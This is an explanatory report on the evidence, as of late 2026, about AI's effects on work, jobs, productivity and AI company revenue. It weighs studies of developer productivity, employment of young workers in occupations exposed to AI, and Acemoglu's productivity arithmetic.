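Studies of work take months to run and publish, and by then better models have usually replaced the ones tested. When METR published the maintainers' verdicts in March 2026, the newest model it had tested was six months old. At the recent pace of growth in time horizons, the length of tasks that models can handle more than triples in six months. The claim that AI fails at 97% of remote work was out of date within nine months.

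This is a good reason not to cite METR's 2025 finding of a slowdown as evidence about current tools, but it doesn't justify dismissing every disappointing result. Some of the obstacles are in organisations rather than models. For example, a better model does not by itself give a company more reviewers or an app more customers.

The evidence on how much new models help is mixed. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three major model releases. The test was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and it could not detect benefits shared by users and non-users. Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed the timing of major model launches. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and software releases by 10%, compared with 180% and 30% for all three generations of tools together. Bottlenecks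 kept the growth in software releases far below the growth in commits, but releases still rose as the tools improved.

Repeating the same test on new models is the best way to tell which findings no longer hold. Epoch AI did this in November 2026 with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

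## Output, jobs and revenue

National statistics on jobs and output can in principle show whether AI is changing the economy as a whole, which tests and field studies cannot, but they also reflect interest rates, immigration and other factors. In late 2026 they show no large effect of AI on jobs or output, while AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

### Jobs and layoffs

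November's unemployment rate of 4.0% makes the American job market look healthier than it is, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million people over the year. If all of them had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would have been about 4.6%. That is an extreme case, since many people leave because they retire. Hiring is also weak, and the government cut its estimates of job growth in September and October by a combined 78,000. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

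Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. The same economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022.

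The difference between the two numbers, 111,000, is not a measure of how many jobs AI has created. The layoff count leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend rather than a head count, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that, as of June, AI was reducing net employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly twice the average number of announced layoffs.

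Announced layoffs also vary too much from month to month to be a reliable measure of what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. The totals probably depend on a few large announcements and on which reasons companies prefer to give at the time.

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing and how long people from jobs exposed to AI stay unemployed, rather than relying on companies' explanations (Fortune, 2026). If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, people should be moving between occupations unusually fast. Early in 2026 the researchers found mostly stability, and their October update still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain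 Unclear* (2026). Goldman finds weaker job growth outside manufacturing, and higher unemployment, in industries that use more AI, but those industries differ in many other ways.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10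 = 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment held steady or rose where they use it to support their own work.

When a graduate becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group. The 19% gap counts that one decision twice, so it is not the share of exposed jobs that AI has destroyed.

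In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates for most of the decline. They show that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half the fall in young people's employment as programmers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and few companies could have reorganised around a new and unreliable chatbot by then.

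They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would seem to single out the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Higher interest rates are a good explanation for the early decline but a poorer one for what followed. On the same measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for occupations' exposure to interest rates or exclude technology firms. Higher rates don't obviously explain why the declines depend on whether people use AI to replace tasks or to support their work.

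*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The paper also reports that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Those estimates were the headline results of earlier versions, at 13% and then 16%, so they measure something different from the new 19%.

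Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among graduates who entered the job market in summer 2026 did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that these graduates' unemployment could be the highest in years. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, its sample is much smaller than ADP's, so their study could miss a moderate effect in a few occupations.

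Graduates may also be taking worse jobs instead of becoming unemployed. The unemployment rate would not show this, because a computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations it usually led to. It finds that, for new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

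AI is probably making it harder for some young people to enter exposed occupations, and the evidence for this is stronger than it was a year ago. Nobody has yet determined how much of the decline is due to AI and how much is due to the hiring slump that began in 2022.

### Productivity and profits

If companies can produce as much with fewer new recruits, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should rise. The first official estimate showed it growing at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth since the same quarter of 2025 was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December the bureau revised these figures to 4.9%, the highest quarterly rate since 2020, and 2.4%.

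A single quarter is a poor guide, and the longer record is less dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these averages:

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to roughly its long-run average. AI may have contributed, but the latest period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Productivity fell slightly over the past year in manufacturing, where chatbots are useful in fewer jobs, so the growth must have come from other sectors. This pattern is consistent with an effect from AI, but it is weak evidence for one.

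The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 37% attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called the effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

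Sceptics can fairly cite the flat 37%, especially as the share of organisations using AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. But the figure measures how many companies see any effect, not the size of the effect. A company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profit to 4% would count once in both years. Personal gains can also disappear before they reach profits, because staff use the saved time for something less valuable or competition forces the company to lower its prices. In the second case, customers benefit, but the gain doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

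The same survey suggests that managers overestimate how quickly AI will reduce employment. In 2025, 32% expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, about twice the share who now report that it did. In 2026, 39% expect a reduction in the coming year.

### What AI companies earn

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than their customers' profits. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had already reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast was higher, at $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, but he thinks it may prove too optimistic.

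Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so $100 billion means about $8.3 billion in a month. For a fast-growing company, the annualised figure is well above its revenue over the previous year. Even if all $100 billion came from the United States, it would be only about 0.3% of the country's annual output.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers could have spent the money on something else. But it reflects the gains buyers expect, which may differ from the gains they get. A company that pays for 10,000 subscriptions may be experimenting, or may fear falling behind, and it can cancel next year. Some buyers are start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money, and some AI products may sell for less than they cost to provide. Revenue would be stronger evidence of lasting change if customers kept renewing at prices that covered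 those costs.

Investment depends even more on expectations. Companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI worldwide in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of the country's output. Building a data centre adds to measured output even if nobody later finds a good use for it. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, $1 trillion of spending has to bring in about $264 billion a year after running costs. That is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by July, although cloud companies also use the equipment for search, advertising and other customers.

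Share prices also reflect investors' guesses about profits many years away. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, while internet use kept growing. Investors had correctly expected the internet to matter but misjudged which companies would profit and when. A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that the technology had failed, nor do high prices now prove that it will transform the economy.

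### Acemoglu's estimate

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity directly. The paper predates most of the capabilities and use described here, so it is no longer a good forecast, but its arithmetic still shows what someone must believe to expect a large effect.

Acemoglu estimated the change in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. If a saving affects only a small part of the economy, the total gain is approximately

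gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He built up the two inputs as follows:

1. AI could take over or assist with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Two early experiments, on customer support and writing, found gains of 14% and 40%, so he took an average saving in labour costs of 27%.
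4. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the saving in total costs is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn.

His figure for the cost saving has held up fairly well. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised software releases 1.3-fold, which means about 23% less labour per release if developers' hours stayed the same. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose between 1.5- and 2.1-fold. On the same assumption, that is 33% to 52% less labour per pull request, though a pull request is not yet a finished product.

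Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks looks much too low. AI already assists 6.3% of American work hours, which is higher than the share of tasks he expected companies to find profitable to do with AI by 2034. The two measures differ, since an assisted hour may include only one trivial question. But his 23% figure came from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a system built for one task. A language model can do thousands of tasks without a new system for each.

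The table applies the same formula to other values. Two of these are projected shares of AI-assisted hours at the end of 2031, 13% if recent growth continues linearly and 25% if it continues exponentially.

| Share of tasks | Saving in labour costs | Total productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 27% | 0.7% |
| 4.6% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 6.3% (hours assisted in 2026) | 27% | 0.9% |
| 13% | 27% | 1.9% |
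| 25% | 27% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 50% | 16% |

The share of tasks therefore matters most. Raising the labour saving from 27% to its maximum of 100% would multiply the result by 3.7, while raising the share of tasks from 4.6% to 100% would multiply it by almost 22. People who expect AI to do most office work by 2031 should expect a large effect, but those who expect it to do only a few more tasks should expect a small one, even if it does them very well.

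Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs they found more plausible and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra growth per year. Over a decade, that adds up to about ten times Acemoglu's total.

A deeper objection is that the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. Acemoglu left out scientific discoveries made with AI because he thought large ones unlikely within ten years. If total factor productivity normally grows by 1% a year and AI made innovation 10% faster, the extra growth would be about 1% over a decade, more than his whole estimate. The mathematical results of 2026 make his assumption look doubtful, although a proof does not by itself lower production costs.

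The formula can also overstate gains, because it works only for small changes. If AI made some tasks almost free, the remaining tasks would account for more of the cost, and speeding up the cheap ones further would add little. The 16% in the last row is therefore much less reliable than the 0.9%.

### Why large effects might not show up yet

A 0.9% gain since ChatGPT appeared would be about a quarter of a percentage point a year. The December revision alone changed the past year's productivity growth by 0.3 points. If Acemoglu's formula is roughly right about today's use, the effect is too small to detect in the national figures.

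A large change in one industry can also have little effect on national growth. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy became 30% more productive over three years, it would add only 0.2 percentage points a year to national growth. So programmers' work can change drastically while the national figures look ordinary.

Reorganisation can even lower measured productivity at first. If a company's 100 staff normally produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI, output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the new procedures are valuable. If output then rises to 120, measured productivity rises by a third. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It can hide a large effect of AI on national productivity only if many companies are reorganising, and Gallup's surveys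 suggest that few have got far.

Official output figures also leave out benefits that nobody pays for. Someone who uses a free chatbot instead of an accountant may be better off, while measured output falls by the accountant's fee. If, for illustration, each of ChatGPT's billion-plus users gained $100 a year beyond what they paid, the total would be around $100 billion, or less than 0.1% of world output. Unmeasured benefits of that size would be too small to hide an economic transformation.

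According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. Employers may be doing the same with AI, in which case steady employment during a period of growth is weak evidence that jobs are safe.

### Telling delay from absence

The claim that AI's effects are only delayed should come with predictions, because without them no evidence could refute it. If the delay is due to the time companies need to reorganise, those that adopted AI in 2023 and 2024 should pull ahead of similar companies that started later, and their lead should grow. Productivity should rise first in computing, finance and professional services, where daily use is highest. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit should start to rise from 37%. If early adopters show no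 gains after five or six years, the effects are probably small rather than delayed.

The recovery from the next recession will test Briggs's explanation. Companies will either rehire in customer service, marketing and junior programming or produce as much as before without rehiring. The layoffs themselves will be weak evidence, because employers always cut jobs in a downturn.

National productivity figures will be able to rule out a very large gain from AI sooner than they can confirm a modest one. An extra two percentage points of growth a year would be hard to miss after two or three years, but an extra 0.3 points could be hard to distinguish from data revisions and business cycles until the 2030s.

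Ordinary economic statistics in 2026 do not count against everyone who expects rapid change, because several of them predicted that the economy would still look normal. Todd wrote in 2025 that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, world economic growth had not accelerated by 2026. AI 2027 described trouble for junior programmers in late 2026 but placed the upheaval later.

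Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman has admitted he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a window that runs to 2030. The AI 2027 forecasters now have less room for delay. They now think AI may outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and they expect rapid transformation to follow. If AI does reach that level by then, several more years of productivity growth near 2% would be hard to reconcile with the transformation they expect.
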